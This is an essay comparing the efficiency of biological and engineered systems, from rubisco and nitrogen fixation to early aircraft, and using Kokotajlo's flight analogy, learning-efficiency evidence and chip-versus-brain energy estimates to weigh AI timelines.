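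Spare capacity can also be a sensible precaution. In a model of the human airways described in *Don't Fall Off the Adaptation Cliff*, each tube divides into two narrower ones, and the best ratio between the new width and the old is 0.794. The measured ratio is about 0.847. After ten divisions, real airways are

(0.847 / 0.794)¹⁰ = about 1.9

times as wide as the model's ideal. Wide airways take up room that the lung could use for exchanging gases. But a tube's resistance to flow rises with the inverse fourth power of its width, so airways that are slightly too narrow do more harm than airways that are slightly too wide. If growth is imprecise, the safest ratio to aim for is above the ideal one. Engineers add safety margins for the same reason.

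#### The case against optimality

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Gould and Lewontin thought that biologists found such explanations too easily. The spandrels are the tapering triangles between the arches under the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Any dome on four round arches has these spaces, but the mosaics in St Mark's fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin argued that some features of organisms are likewise by-products of ancestry, growth or the general body plan.

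Gould and Lewontin mainly objected that biologists split an animal into traits, explained each as the best design for some job and, when that failed, called the shortfall a trade-off with another job. In one of their examples, a researcher placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests on three occasions. The resident males attacked the dummy and their own mates most fiercely before there were eggs. The researcher concluded that males guard against infidelity while it can still reduce the number of offspring they father. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the later attacks were weaker because the birds had learned to recognise the dummy. Another team repeated the work with a related species, found no such behaviour and proposed a new adaptive reason for the difference.

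This is a serious objection to judging efficiency from organisms. If every shortfall counts as a hidden trade-off, no measurement could show that a design is poor. But the objection doesn't show that designs are poor, and a proposed trade-off can be tested. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism*, also separate the claim that selection shaped a trait from the claim that the trait is optimal, which people on both sides tended to conflate. Nearly everyone accepts the first claim for wings and eyes, but a forecaster who treats the brain as close to the best possible needs the second.

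### Is rubisco a bad enzyme?

Rubisco is a good test of evolution because it has had more than three billion years to improve and nearly all life depends on it. Bouvier, Emms and colleagues (2021), in *Rubisco Adaptation Is More Limited by Phylogenetic Constraint Than by Catalytic Trade-off*, report that its unwanted reaction with oxygen can account for a quarter of all rubisco reactions in land plants. Rubisco is also slow, and plants compensate by making a lot of it. *Machine learning–assisted directed evolution of plant Rubisco* puts its share of the soluble protein in leaves at 20–50%.

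The defence of rubisco is that it can't be faster without becoming less selective. Its chemistry gives some reason to expect this. Most enzymes recognise a molecule by binding it, but rubisco mainly relies on how easily each gas reacts with a sugar that it already holds. Changing its preference for CO₂ can therefore disturb other steps of the reaction, as *Photorespiratory Engineering from an Evolutionary Perspective* explains. However, chemists' understanding of the mechanism is limited, as Tcherkez, Bathellier and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in a commentary on *Directions for Optimization of Photosynthetic Carbon Fixation*.

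C4 plants provide some of the best evidence for the trade-off, because the CO₂ they concentrate around the enzyme makes selectivity less important. In the data that Bouvier and colleagues used, C4 rubiscos averaged 4.2 reactions per second, compared with 3.2 for C3 rubiscos, and were about 12% less selective.

A much larger survey, *Rubisco is slow across the tree of life* (de Pins, Malbranke and colleagues, 2025), looked for fast rubiscos in bacteria and other microbes and measured more than 250. The median, including earlier measurements, was 7 reactions per second at 30 °C, compared with about 20–80 for typical enzymes in central metabolism. No natural version exceeded about 30. The fastest came mostly from microbes that concentrate CO₂ or live with little oxygen, as the trade-off predicts. The team concluded that rubisco has probably reached "Pareto optimality", where improving one property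 must make another worse. The survey is strong evidence that nature has no very fast rubisco, but it measured only speed, so it is weaker evidence that the slow ones gain something in return.

#### Ancestry or chemistry?

Flamholz (2019) notes that in the dataset behind *Revisiting tradeoffs between rubisco kinetic parameters*, rubisco's speed varies less than twofold and its selectivity by only about 30%. Flamholz takes this as a sign of tight chemical constraints, but related enzymes would also be similar if they had not had time to diverge.

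Bouvier and colleagues tested this explanation on 137 flowering plants. Two close relatives with fast, unselective rubiscos may have inherited both properties from one ancestor, so they shouldn't count as two independent examples of a trade-off. When they corrected for shared ancestry, every trade-off became weaker. The strongest, between speed and how tightly the enzyme binds CO₂, explained about 21–37% of the variation, and most of the others explained less than 9%. Ancestry had limited rubisco's evolution more than all the trade-offs combined.

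Other results also suggest that plants could have a better enzyme:

- In a later study, Bouvier, Emms and Kelly (2024), in *Rubisco is evolving for improved catalytic efficiency and CO2 assimilation in plants*, found continuous selection towards both higher speed and higher selectivity. An enzyme already at its best compromise could not keep improving on both.
- The rubiscos of red algae and their relatives tend to be highly selective while giving up less speed, according to *Red Rubiscos and opportunities for engineering green plants*.
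- Laboratory engineering has pushed several kinds of rubisco beyond their natural limits, *Machine learning–assisted directed evolution of plant Rubisco* reports. Hoffmann, Knave and colleagues (2026), in *The fitness landscape of a form II rubisco in a photosynthetic bacterium*, screened 15,000 variants of a fast bacterial version to guide changes that help it tolerate oxygen.

Neither side is completely right about rubisco. The trade-off is real but weak, and plants seem to be evolving slowly towards a better compromise. Nothing so far suggests that a rubisco 100 times as fast is possible, though a search of natural enzymes can't rule it out. The lesson for other enzymes and organs is that even long, strong selection doesn't guarantee an optimum.

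### A further comparison: making ammonia

Plants need nitrogen, but they can't use the nitrogen gas in air because its two atoms share a very strong bond. Some bacteria break this bond with an enzyme called nitrogenase, and many of them live in the roots of legumes, which feed them sugar. Industry uses the Haber–Bosch process, which combines nitrogen with hydrogen over an iron catalyst at 400–500 °C and more than 100 times atmospheric pressure. The hydrogen usually comes from natural gas, or from coal in much of China. Both routes produce ammonia, so it is fair to compare the energy they use per tonne.

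The textbook equation for nitrogenase is

N₂ + 8 H⁺ + 8 e⁻ + 16 ATP → 2 NH₃ + H₂ + 16 ADP + 16 phosphate

A cell gets about 30 ATP from a molecule of glucose, or 24 electrons if it uses the glucose as a source of electrons instead. The glucose needed for two molecules of ammonia is therefore

16/30 + 8/24 = 0.87 molecules

A mole of glucose holds 2.8 megajoules, and two moles of ammonia weigh 34 grams, so this comes to about 71 gigajoules (GJ) per tonne. A living legume also has to grow and maintain the root nodules that house the bacteria. It is commonly estimated to use about 6 grams of carbon for each gram of nitrogen it fixes, which is roughly 190 GJ per tonne of ammonia, though measurements vary widely.

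| Route | Energy per tonne of ammonia | Multiple of the physical minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Physical minimum, from nitrogen and water | 20 GJ | 1 |
| Best gas-fed factories | About 28 GJ | 1.4 |
| World average for factories | About 46 GJ | 2.3 |
| Nitrogenase, counting only its own sugar | 71 GJ | 3.6 |
| Whole legume | About 190 GJ | 10 |

The factory figures include the energy in the gas or coal that supplies the hydrogen. The average factory uses between a quarter and two-thirds as much energy as the biological route, depending on whether the biological figure includes the rest of the legume.

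#### Do the causes predict this?

Operating temperature and evolutionary history help explain why nitrogenase, the enzyme that fixes nitrogen, uses more energy than a factory. Combining nitrogen with hydrogen releases energy, but nitrogenase still uses 16 ATP per nitrogen molecule to make this very stable molecule react at soil temperature. A factory uses heat and pressure instead and recovers much of the energy. Nitrogenase also evolved before the air contained much oxygen. Oxygen destroys the enzyme, so legumes have to use energy to keep it out of contact with oxygen inside their nodules.

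Producers also have a financial reason to save energy. Fuel is usually the largest cost of making ammonia, and they have worked hard to reduce it. The fertiliser industry's association, IFA (2014), reported that a typical new plant used 30% less energy per tonne than one built 40 years earlier. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), ammonia production accounts for about 2% of the world's final energy use, nearly all of it from fossil fuels. The IEA says cleaner methods typically cost 10–100% more per tonne, which helps to explain why few producers use them.

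The causes don't predict the size of the gap, and they are easy to apply after the fact. If nitrogenase had won, someone could have explained it by billions of years of selection and how valuable sugar is to a plant. Gould and Lewontin's complaint about adaptive explanations applies here too. A better test would be to write down a prediction for each remaining problem on the AI Impacts list before looking up the numbers.

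The result also depends on whether the comparison measures energy per tonne made or per tonne that crops take up. Crops take up only about half of the nitrogen that farmers spread, which doubles the average factory's figure to 92 GJ per tonne taken up. That is more than the energy in the sugar that nitrogenase itself uses, but still about half the total for the whole legume. The bacteria also make ammonia in small amounts at the root, whereas Haber–Bosch factories often make over 1,000 tonnes a day and are much less efficient when small.

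### What to expect, and where brains fit

Engineers should beat biology when they can use heat, metals or fuels that organisms can't, and are under strong pressure to save the resource being measured. They should roughly match it when both have been under that pressure and are near similar physical limits, as in long-distance flight. They should trail when energy is cheap, when the device has to be very small or build itself, or when nobody understands the natural version well enough to reproduce what it does.

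| Condition | Does it hold for brains? |
|---|---|
| Organisms have had a strong reason to save energy | Yes. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest |
| Engineers can use better materials | Yes for speed, since electronic signals travel far faster than nerve impulses |
| Engineers have a strong reason to save energy | Partly |
| The parts must be very small | Yes, but transistors are already smaller than synapses |
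| The device must grow and repair itself | Yes for brains, no for computers |
| Engineers understand the natural version | Only partly, and least of all how it learns from so little experience |
| Both are near similar physical limits | Disputed |

The third condition is the most likely to change. Suppose an AI chip costs $30,000 and draws one kilowatt for four years. It uses about 35,000 kilowatt-hours, which cost $1,750 at $0.05 each, or 6% of the price of the chip. At those prices, a designer gains more from a faster chip than from a more energy-efficient one, although energy can matter more than its share of the cost when power is scarce. A robot or a phone has to carry its own battery, so its designers have the same reason to save energy as the makers of heart pumps.

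## Must a machine match biology's efficiency to be useful?

A machine can be useful without matching biology's efficiency. The Wright Flyer used about ten times as much energy to carry each kilogram as a godwit does, and a dialysis machine uses at least 27 times as much power as a pair of kidneys. But the Flyer began the age of aviation, and dialysis keeps people alive. AI models are inefficient learners too, since they train on far more text than anyone could read, but by late 2026 they had proved long-open theorems and could do software tasks that take skilled people a day or more. Extra resources can't always replace understanding, though. Engines strong enough for flight existed roughly a decade before anyone could steer an aircraft reliably.

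### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, argued that the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence that AI is hard to build. Kokotajlo was then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk. The argument has five steps:

1. Evolution tends to produce complex, efficient designs that people struggle to understand, even where simple, wasteful ones would serve people's purposes.
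2. So the brain would look the way it does even if a simple neural network ten times its size could match it.
3. Its efficiency therefore says very little about whether such a network would work.
4. Extra resources make it easier to find a design that works.
5. So transformative AI could arrive soon after developers can afford networks as large as a brain and train them for the equivalent of a human lifetime.

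The first step relies on the disadvantages of a wasteful brain. A brain ten times as large would use about 200 watts, nearly tripling the energy a resting person needs. It would also make birth harder and movement slower. A childhood ten times as long would provide more experience, but also more time in which a predator could kill the child. Evolution was already acting on millions of individuals over millions of generations, so it could refine brains with few extra resources. Kokotajlo adds that some of the brain's complexity may serve to make people want things that lead to offspring, rather than to make them clever.

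The second and third steps are a point about probability. Evidence changes the odds that AI is hard to build according to

new odds = old odds × P(efficient brain, if AI is hard) / P(efficient brain, if AI is easy)

If the two probabilities are equal, the odds stay the same. Suppose someone starts at even odds that AI is hard, and thinks the first probability is 95% and the second is 80%. Their estimate that AI is hard then rises only from 50% to 54%.

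This reasoning is sound, but it covers only the brain's efficiency. If researchers try for decades to build a machine that learns as quickly as a child and fail, their failure is separate, stronger evidence.

In the fourth step, Kokotajlo claims that many more designs would fly with an engine 100 times as powerful, including crude ones such as a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that a failed design will work if someone makes it bigger, and says that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would not have flown even with that engine.

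He later acknowledged a flaw in that example. A low centre of gravity doesn't steady the craft, because the rotors' thrust tilts along with it. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, Orville and Wilbur Wright recall that earlier experimenters had also hung the weight far below the wings, and that their machines swung like pendulums. A modern quadcopter has enough power to fly without wings, despite its very crude aerodynamics, but it still needs a computer to keep it level by constantly adjusting the speed of each rotor.

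### Engines and bird muscle

Kokotajlo's evidence is the invention of powered flight. He imagines someone in the late 1800s who predicts that flying machines will appear within a few years of engines matching bird muscle in specific power. He had guessed that specific power was the key variable before he looked at any data. A research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected figures for engines from different years, which show that engines matched bird muscle at about the time of the Wright brothers' first powered flight, in December 1903. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented powered flight but not the decade in which it was invented.

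Nanjajjar admits several gaps in the data. He could not find the power or weight of many engines. Most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, perhaps half of which was not engine. The figure for bird muscle comes from a single species, although he thinks the graph would look much the same if the true figure were twice or half as high.

The Wrights' engine does fit the claim. Hobbs, in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design*, gives its weight as 140–180 pounds and its power during the first flights as about 12 horsepower. According to *Wright Engines & Props*, the higher weight includes water and oil. In metric units, its specific power was

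8,950 watts / 81.6 kg = about 110 watts per kilogram

or about 140 at the lower weight. Measurements of pigeons' flight muscle range from about 50 watts per kilogram in level flight to about 270 in slow, flapping flight, so the engine falls within the range for a bird.

That range is wide enough to make the prediction vague. Octave Chanute, an engineer and glider builder, said in his introduction to a lecture by Wilbur Wright that the lightest steam engines had gone from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10 in 15 years (Wright (1901), *Some Aeronautical Experiments*). That is a rise from 27 to 164 watts per kilogram, or about 13% a year. At this rate, engines passed the pigeon's lower figure in about 1891 and would have passed the higher one in about 1905. Flight arrived between those dates, but "a few years after parity" could have meant almost any date from the early 1890s to 1910.

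There is also no physical reason why bird muscle should set the threshold. The power that an aircraft needs for each kilogram of its total weight is

P / m = g·v / (η × L/D)

where v is its airspeed and η is now the efficiency of the propellers. Orville Wright's telegram home, reprinted in NASA's *The Wind and Beyond* (2023), gives the Flyer's airspeed as 31 miles an hour, or 14 metres per second. With its pilot it weighed about 340 kg, so it had 26 watts per kilogram, and its propellers were 66% efficient. It could therefore stay up with a lift-to-drag ratio of about 8. The Gossamer Albatross later flew on roughly 250 watts from a cyclist's legs at a total weight of about 100 kg, which is a tenth of the Flyer's power per kilogram. The engine that an inventor needs depends on how good the rest of the design is.

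#### Did anyone know the key variable in advance?

Some engineers identified the key variable at the time, without the hindsight of knowing which machine flew. George Cayley, an English landowner who designed the first modern-looking glider in 1804, calculated how much power flight would take. NASA suggests that he then turned to balloons for four decades because steam engines were far too heavy. Chanute told his audience in 1901 that engineers had long seen the lack of a light motor as the great obstacle.

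Cayley could make that calculation because he had some idea of how lift and drag work. There is no similar theory for AI. Researchers can measure how a model's performance improves with size and training, but they can't calculate from first principles how large a network must be to manage a company. There is therefore less reason to think that size and training time are the key variables for AI than there was in 1901 to think that engine power was the key variable for flight.

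### Control and propellers

The rival explanation for the date is that the Wrights solved problems that lighter engines could not solve. In the lecture, Wright said inventors already knew how to build good enough wings and engines, and only balance and steering remained to be solved. The brothers thought nobody had practiced enough. They estimated that the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal had spent about five hours in the air over five years, in glides lasting seconds.

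The Wright brothers learned to control a glider before they built an engine. They twisted the wings to keep the glider level, measured the lift of nearly 50 wing shapes and made almost 1,000 glides in the autumn of 1902. The engine took much less work. Wright and Wright report that they had a first version running six weeks after they started designing it.

If engine power had been the main obstacle, other people should have flown first.

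| Machine | Power | Weight with crew | Watts per kg | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ader's Éole, 1890 | 10–12 hp | 330 kg | 23–27 | Uncontrolled hop of about 50 metres |
| Maxim's biplane, 1894 | 360 hp | 3,600 kg | 74 | Rose a few inches and hit its guard rail |
| Langley's Aerodrome, 1903 | 53 hp | About 340 kg | About 116 | Fell into the Potomac River twice |
| Wright Flyer, 1903 | 12 hp | 340 kg | 26 | Four flights, the longest 59 seconds |
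| Santos-Dumont's 14-bis, 1906 | 50 hp | About 300 kg | About 124 | Flew 220 metres |

French engineer Clément Ader's 1890 aircraft had about as much power per kilogram as the Wrights' 1903 Flyer, and its steam engine was considerably lighter than the Flyer's engine. The machine built by Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, had nearly three times as much power per kilogram as the Flyer, but NASA describes it as structurally weak, aerodynamically unsound and without effective controls.

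The Aerodrome, an aircraft designed by Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had by far the best engine of its day. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *The Aerodrome* gives the engine's weight as 125 pounds, which makes its specific power about 700 watts per kilogram, more than six times that of the Wrights' engine. Google Arts & Culture reports that no engine had a better power-to-weight ratio until 1906. The Aerodrome still failed twice, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew successfully.

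These comparisons are rough. Hobbs warns that the builders of early engines rarely had their power ratings checked. The Aerodrome's failures also don't clearly show that control was the problem, since it seems to have caught on its catapult on the first attempt. A rebuilt Aerodrome with an 80-horsepower engine did fly in 1914, but none of its pilots could turn it more than a few degrees.

The last row of the table supports Kokotajlo. Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian working in Paris, flew only three years after the Wrights, with worse aerodynamics and almost five times the Flyer's power per kilogram. The extra power made up for much of what he didn't know about wings, but he still couldn't steer well. The Wrights sometimes lost control in turns until the end of September 1905, and soon afterwards they were making long circling flights. European pilots were still well behind them in 1908.

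The propellers are a clearer case of insight doing the work of a better engine. The Wrights treated a propeller as a wing moving in a spiral and calculated its shape from their own measurements. Their 66% efficiency was about a third better than Maxim or Langley had achieved. If the Flyer needed all 12 horsepower, then with propellers like Maxim's it would have needed

12 × 0.66 / 0.50 = about 16 horsepower

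and Wright and Wright report that the engine could deliver 16 horsepower for only a few seconds. Better propellers made the difference between flying and not flying that December. But at Chanute's rate of progress, engines would have made up the same ground in about two and a half years.

Both explanations are partly right, because a practical aircraft needed a light enough engine and a pilot who could control it. The date of the invention was the later of two dates:

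practical flight = the later of (engine light enough, control understood)

Nobody flew in 1850 because engines weren't good enough, but by Maxim's trial in 1894 the obstacle was control. The Wrights made their circling flights in 1905, 11 years after that trial, rather than the "few years" Kokotajlo's imaginary optimist predicted. That error is small compared with the century since Cayley's glider, but large for anyone planning around the date.

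### When more power is not enough

Flapping aircraft show that more power can't always make up for a poor design. For centuries, people tried to fly like birds by beating wings of cloth and feathers, and some jumped to their deaths from towers. More power would not have saved them, because they expected one moving part to provide lift, thrust and control together. Cayley separated these jobs, using a fixed wing for lift and something else for thrust. Engines are now far better than the Wrights', but large flapping aircraft still barely fly. In 2006, a piloted one built in Toronto stayed up for 14 seconds with help from a small jet engine.

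But aviation didn't need flapping, because propellers could provide thrust instead. Engineers can often get the result they want without copying biology's method. Every aircraft does need some form of control, though, to stay upright. So for any feature of the brain, it matters whether AI needs the feature itself or only its result.

Artificial organs provide examples on both sides. The dialysis machine supports Kokotajlo's view, because mains electricity makes up for its poor efficiency. But more electricity hasn't made an artificial liver possible, because nobody understands all the jobs a liver does.

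Nuclear fusion shows that a technology can remain unfinished decades after its key variables are known, even if researchers steadily improve them. Stars prove that fusion can release energy, as birds prove that flight is possible. In the 1950s the physicist John Lawson worked out how hot and dense the fuel must be, and how long it must stay that way. Researchers have made enormous progress on all three, but larger machines brought new instabilities, and there is still no fusion power station.

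Flight may also have been an unusually easy problem. It evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-level intelligence evolved once. This suggests that flight was easier to evolve, but large brains may be rare because their benefits seldom justify the energy they use, not because they are hard to produce. Kokotajlo himself calls the precedent of flight weak evidence and would like to see more cases to find out whether it is typical.

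### What an efficiency objection has to show

Kokotajlo doesn't dismiss every objection based on the brain's advantages. Someone who thinks that AI is far off because it lacks a property of the brain has to argue for two things:

- Transformative AI probably needs the property.
- Developers won't find a way to provide it fairly soon after they have enough size and training time.

The second is harder to show than it looks, because developers can search through designs faster than evolution did, borrow ideas from biology, or add so much of another resource that a cruder version of the property is enough.

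Energy efficiency fails the first test for short flights, since the Flyer flew without it, but passes for ocean crossings, where an aircraft has to carry all its fuel. Flight control passes the first test for every flight. A sceptic in 1895 could have said, correctly, that control was essential and would take more than a few years to solve, though it was solved about a decade later.

#### Learning from little data

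The main example is learning from little data. In a weak version of the objection, transformative AI must be distant because people learn from far fewer examples than AI does, and this ability matters a great deal to them. Kokotajlo replies that a bird as wasteful as an aeroplane would soon die, yet aeroplanes are useful.

He then builds a stronger version, based partly on an argument of Cotra's, that addresses the first test. An AI that learns slowly could still answer calls or drive lorries, because there are plenty of examples to learn from. But transformative AI would have to do jobs such as managing corporations, designing new chips or writing AI theory. By the time a slow learner had enough experience of such a job, the world would have changed, or the AI's mistakes would have done too much damage.

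The argument for the second is that researchers have tried for decades to make AI learn from less data. Larger networks do learn from fewer examples, but if the existing trend holds, networks a few orders of magnitude larger would still need more examples than people do. Searching for a better design as evolution did might take far more computation than anyone has. And if small networks can't learn efficiently after decades of work, there is little reason to expect large ones to do so after another decade.

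Kokotajlo calls this a good argument, but it did not convince him. He had made up its factual claims to be plausible, had not checked them, and suspected that some were false.

### What AI has shown since 2021

Results since then count strongly against the first half of that argument. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need over 3,500 lifetimes of 70 years to read Llama 3's training text. Developers rarely publish how much text their newest models train on, but it is also vastly more than a person reads. Yet such models have solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, and they can do a day's work or more on a software project. Proving new theorems is close to the kind of theoretical work that was supposed to need a learner as efficient as a person.

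So high performance on difficult intellectual work does not require human-like learning efficiency. The clearest successes, however, are in fields where a computer can check the answers, for example by verifying a formal proof or running a program's tests. A developer can then give a model millions of practice problems without paying anyone to mark them.

A model that learned slowly in training, from trillions of words, can also learn quickly during a task. It can pick up a new notation from one page of a document and use it correctly on the next. This weakens the claim that a slow learner's skills would go out of date. But most models lose what they learned this way when the task ends, unless someone saves it as notes, whereas an employee keeps improving for years.

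Evidence against the second half of the argument, that efficient learning was decades away, appeared within a year. In late 2021, after about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari video games, a system called EfficientZero scored higher than a human tester on the median game. The gain came from better algorithms, which learned to predict what would happen in the game and plan ahead. But these games are very simple compared with a language or a job, and the small language models trained on children's conversations still learned much less than children do.

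AI's progress has also come from researchers' insights, not just from more computing power. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms account for nearly half of the recent growth in effective computation. They let AI do more with the same hardware, much as efficient propellers let the Flyer do more with the same engine, though the gain in AI has been larger.

#### Where experience is expensive

Whether AI can reach every human ability in this way depends partly on the cost of practice:

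cost of learning = amount of experience × cost of each piece

Suppose an AI needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person. If a programmer learns from 2,000 exercises, the AI needs 2 million, which would cost $200,000 at 10 cents each. If a manager learns from ten years of running a company, the AI needs 10,000 company-years. Nobody can supply that much experience, so a developer would have to rely on simulations, or on skills carrying over from the text and other tasks the model has learned from. We don't yet know how far such skills carry over. The same uncertainty affects physical work, because a robot that practises in simulation may meet surfaces and obstacles that the simulation left out.

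#### How much waste is affordable?

An AI could use far more power than a brain and still cost less than a human worker. At $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, $50 buys 1,000 kilowatt-hours, so an AI that replaced a worker paid $50 an hour could use a megawatt, 50,000 times the brain's 20 watts, before its electricity cost more than the worker. But the chips cost much more than the electricity. The $30,000 one-kilowatt chip described earlier, run for four years, costs about 90 cents an hour including electricity. At that rate, $50 an hour covers about 55 chips, which together draw 55 kilowatts, about 2,800 times as much as a brain.

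This allowance applies only to work that an AI can do from a data centre. A robot that carried the same 55 kilowatts of computing on board would drain 10 kilograms of batteries as good as the Zephyr drone's in about five minutes.

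## What does the record suggest about the brain?

Wings, leaves and kidneys are weak evidence about the brain, but chips can be compared with it directly. A leading chip of 2026 does about a seventh as much arithmetic per joule as the brain if matching the brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but nobody knows that figure to within a factor of 100 either way. The largest known training run used about 500 times as much computation as a brain does in a human lifetime. Multiplying that lifetime's computation by Christiano's typical gap between biological and engineered devices gives 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, which developers have already reached. But learning algorithms improve much faster than wings or solar cells did, so a ratio measured on devices is a poor guide to how long the gap in learning will last.

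### Chips against brains

Christiano's survey compared the brain with the V100, an Nvidia graphics chip from 2017. He put the chip at 50 trillion FLOP/s on 300 watts and the brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, which makes the brain 300 times more energy-efficient. He then cut the gap to between one and two orders of magnitude for three reasons. The V100 figure was for 16-bit numbers, while 8 bits probably suit the brain's operations better. The chip could also move more data per calculation than a brain-like program would need, and 10¹⁵ was at the top of his range for the brain.

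According to Nvidia, a 100-megawatt data centre holds 40,000 chips of its current design, Rubin. That is 2,500 watts per chip, including a share of the power used by the site's other equipment.

| Device | FLOP/s | Watts | FLOP per joule | Brain's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, as Christiano rated it | 5 × 10¹³ | 300 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 300 times |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 2,500 | 1.6 × 10¹² | 31 times |
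| Rubin, 8-bit | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ | 2,500 | 7 × 10¹² | 7 times |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | 2,500 | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 3.6 times |
| Brain, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10¹⁵ | 20 | 5 × 10¹³ | – |

These are peak speeds. Training runs typically achieve between a third and a half of the peak, which would increase the sevenfold lead to between 14 and 21 times. But the V100's 300 watts cover only the chip, so the table understates how much chips have improved.

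The uncertainty about the brain is far larger than any of these corrections. Carlsmith found a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible for the brain. At the low end, Rubin at 8 bits is 14 times as efficient as the brain. At the high end, the brain is about 700 times as efficient as Rubin. The choice of figure within this range changes the result by a factor of 10,000, while nine years of chip design changed it by a factor of about 40.

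#### Memory

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* proposes measuring a computer's communication as well as its arithmetic, because moving information around a machine also takes time, space and wiring. Chips look much worse when measured by communication.

If a brain-sized network has 10¹⁴ weights, roughly one per synapse, and uses one byte for each, it needs about 350 Rubin chips, which have 288 gigabytes of fast memory each. Together the chips draw nearly 900 kilowatts, more than 40,000 times what a brain uses. They could also do the arithmetic of about 6,000 brains, so the sevenfold figure applies only if thousands of copies run at once and share one set of weights. Jacob Cannell, a programmer who works on graphics chips and AI, made the same point about the chips of 2021 in *Brain Efficiency* (2022). He estimated that it would take about 1,000 of them to hold a brain-sized network,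 and that they could then run 1,000 copies of it.

All of a chatbot's users can share one model, but sharing would not suit a population of AIs that each learned from their own experience, because their weights would soon differ.

#### Build cost

Christiano converted the price of 20 V100s into 1.2 million kilowatt-hours, against about 2 kilowatt-hours for a brain. Price overstates the energy used in manufacturing, as it did for solar panels and cameras. A Rubin chip with its stacked memory contains very roughly 150 square centimetres of silicon. Making it would take around 200 kilowatt-hours, at the 1–2 kilowatt-hours per square centimetre used earlier for image sensors. One chip does the arithmetic of 17 brains, so matching one brain's arithmetic takes only about six times the energy of making a brain. Matching a brain's memory takes 350 chips, which raises the ratio to about 35,000. Including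 racks and buildings would increase both ratios.

### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum on the energy that an ordinary computer must use. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the cost of erasing a bit, which means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, and since the laws of physics don't let that difference simply disappear, it has to pass into the surroundings as heat. The least heat is

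E = k·T·ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule pays for around 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Applying the limit to AI requires an estimate of how many bit erasures a FLOP needs. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a note from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) reason that an 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it loses at least 8 bits. They round this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That makes the limit 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, about 4 million times the efficiency of Rubin. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the limit is about 600,000 times the brain's efficiency. The ratio would be 60 million at 10¹³ FLOP/s and 6,000 at 10¹⁷.

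The limit also caps how much computation a brain could be doing. At body temperature, 20 watts pays for

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) = about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second

or 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at ten erasures each. This is one reason why Carlsmith thought it unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, although the argument isn't airtight. The physicist Jared Kaplan, in notes of a conversation published by Open Philanthropy, compared such a bound to limiting the number of fraudulent votes in a US election by the population of the world. He still found it useful against the view that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes.

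### How close is the brain to the limit?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the brain is far from the best possible design, writing that "biology is simply not that efficient". After each signal, a neuron has to pump thousands of ions back across every stretch of its membrane. Yudkowsky estimated that this makes the brain about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, close to the figure of 600,000 above.

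Yudkowsky contrasted neurons, which he considers wasteful, with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of a cell's ATP and may be close to 100% efficient. ATP synthase is over 1.5 billion years old, and almost everything a cell does depends on it. Neurons are younger, and whatever lets people reason about mathematics or engineering is younger still. Yudkowsky argues that if evolution left neurons so wasteful, it is very unlikely to have perfected this kind of reasoning.

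Yudkowsky also argues that some tasks should take far fewer operations on a chip than in a brain, because a chip can do many more steps in sequence. Most neurons fire no more than about 200 times a second, so recognising something at a glance can take at most about 100 sequential steps. A chip can do a billion sequential steps a second. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one by doing its jobs in turn, but the reverse often fails, because many calculations need the result of one step before they can start the next.

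#### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Cannell reached almost the opposite conclusion about hardware: the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the energy limit for a computer of its size, and graphics chips are one to two orders from theirs. The argument starts from errors. Heat jostles everything in a computer, and the chance that it flips a bit held in place by an energy E is roughly

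error = e^(−E / kT)

At the Landauer energy, kT·ln 2, the probability of error is one half, so the bit is useless. Reducing errors to a level a digital chip can tolerate takes roughly 1 electronvolt (eV), about 50 times the Landauer energy.

Two further costs come from how brains and chips are built:

- **Wiring:** Cannell treats a wire as a chain of pieces about a nanometre long, each of which loses energy for every bit that passes. At about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, the brain's wiring would need around 1 watt for reliable signals.
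- **Synapses:** A synapse works with continuously varying amounts, not with ones and zeros, and the random behaviour of individual ions blurs them. Cannell estimates that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 ions or electrons at 0.1 eV each. For 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second, that comes to between about 0.1 and 1 watt.

The total is roughly a tenth of what a brain uses.

Cannell also answers the argument from speed, at least on energy. A computer uses more power the more often its parts switch. By his estimate, an artificial brain that used 10 watts at the brain's own speed would need 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times as fast and 10 megawatts to run a million times as fast. So a slow brain with a huge memory may be a good use of 10 watts. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who was counting operations. A faster machine could still use less energy on a task if it needed far fewer operations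 to do it.

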